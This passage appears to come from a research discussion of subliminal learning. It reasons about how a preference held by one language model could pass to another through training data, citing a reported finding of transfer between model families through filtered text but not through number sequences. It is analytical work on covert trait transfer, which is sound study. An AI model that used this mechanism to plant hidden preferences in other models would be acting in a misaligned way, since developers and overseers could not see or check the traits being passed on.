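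Under log-linearity, different models could have similar vectors for the same replies even if their weights are not similar. Data that reflect a preference in one model could then teach that preference to another. Tang and colleagues report that Aden-Ali and colleagues found transfer between model families, but through filtered natural-language text, which can carry much more meaning than numbers. This result shows that transfer through ordinary text does not require the same starting weights. Transfer through numbers would require different models to have similar vectors for number sequences, which the result does not show.
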